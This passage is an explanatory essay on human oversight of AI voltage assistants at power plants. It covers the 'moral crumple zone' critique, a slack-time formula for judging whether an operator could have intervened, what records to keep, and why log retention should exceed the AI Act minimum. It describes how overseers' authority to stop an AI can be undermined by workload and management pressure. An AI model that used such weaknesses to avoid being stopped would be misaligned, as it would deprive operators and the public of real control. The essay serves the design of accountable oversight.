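Critics object that naming an overseer can give the company someone to blame, while the people who chose the software, the staffing and the alarm settings escape scrutiny. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cite Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

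The objection is strong because such a job can look reasonable on paper. Suppose one operator oversees voltage assistants at five plants, and each assistant may make up to 12 changes an hour. If checking a change takes two minutes, the operator could face 120 minutes of checking in one hour. The form would list a trained, certified overseer with full authority to stop the AI, even though nobody could check that many changes in time.

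The overseer's position should still be named, because otherwise nobody would have clear authority to stop the AI. Overseers should be responsible only for what they can control, and records should show what that was. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful oversight are a useful guide. The overseer must have the right information, notice and understand it, be able and permitted to act, and have an action available that still works in the time left.

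For any incident, an investigator can calculate how much time the overseer had to spare:

$$m = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{need}}$$

Here $t_{\text{alarm}}$ is when a clear warning appeared, $t_{\text{last}}$ is the last moment when action would have worked, and $t_{\text{need}}$ is how long operators take in realistic drills. Suppose the alarm sounded at 14:02, the damage became unavoidable at 14:10, and operators need 12 minutes. They had only 8 minutes, so $m$ is minus four minutes. The operator could not have prevented the damage, and the investigation should turn to whoever set the alarm. If $m$ had been plus 15 minutes, it would be fair to ask the operator what happened, though three other alarms sounding at the same time might still explain the failure to act.

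The calculation needs more than a list of approvals. The company should keep:

- what the operator's screen showed at the time, including the age of the data;
- the AI's version, its permissions and any requests the gate rejected;
- the operator's other tasks, alarms and phone calls in that hour;
- drill times and the results of planted errors;
- every use of the off switch, and how managers responded;
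- warnings from operators about workload or faulty tools, and who answered them.

The record of managers' responses matters because it can help explain why operators stop an assistant less often. Suppose operators stop an assistant 12 times in its first year, and after each stop a manager demands a written justification. The next year they stop it twice. The assistant may have improved, or the operators may have learned that using their authority gets them into trouble. The written policy would be the same in both cases, but engineers can tell the difference by checking whether the assistant made fewer harmful requests in the second year. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can also discourage operators from intervening if they reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly.

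Operators can also be judged unfairly from records. A four-second approval looks like negligence if the log doesn't show that 30 recommendations arrived in that hour. The same record should therefore include workload data, and operators should be able to see it. Someone outside operations should hold the files so that neither the supplier nor the operator's manager can edit them.

The AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months of logs is too little to compare one winter with the next, or to notice that operators' approvals have become much quicker over a year. A company that wants to detect such changes should keep logs for at least two years, and keep the original safety assessment for as long as the AI is in service.
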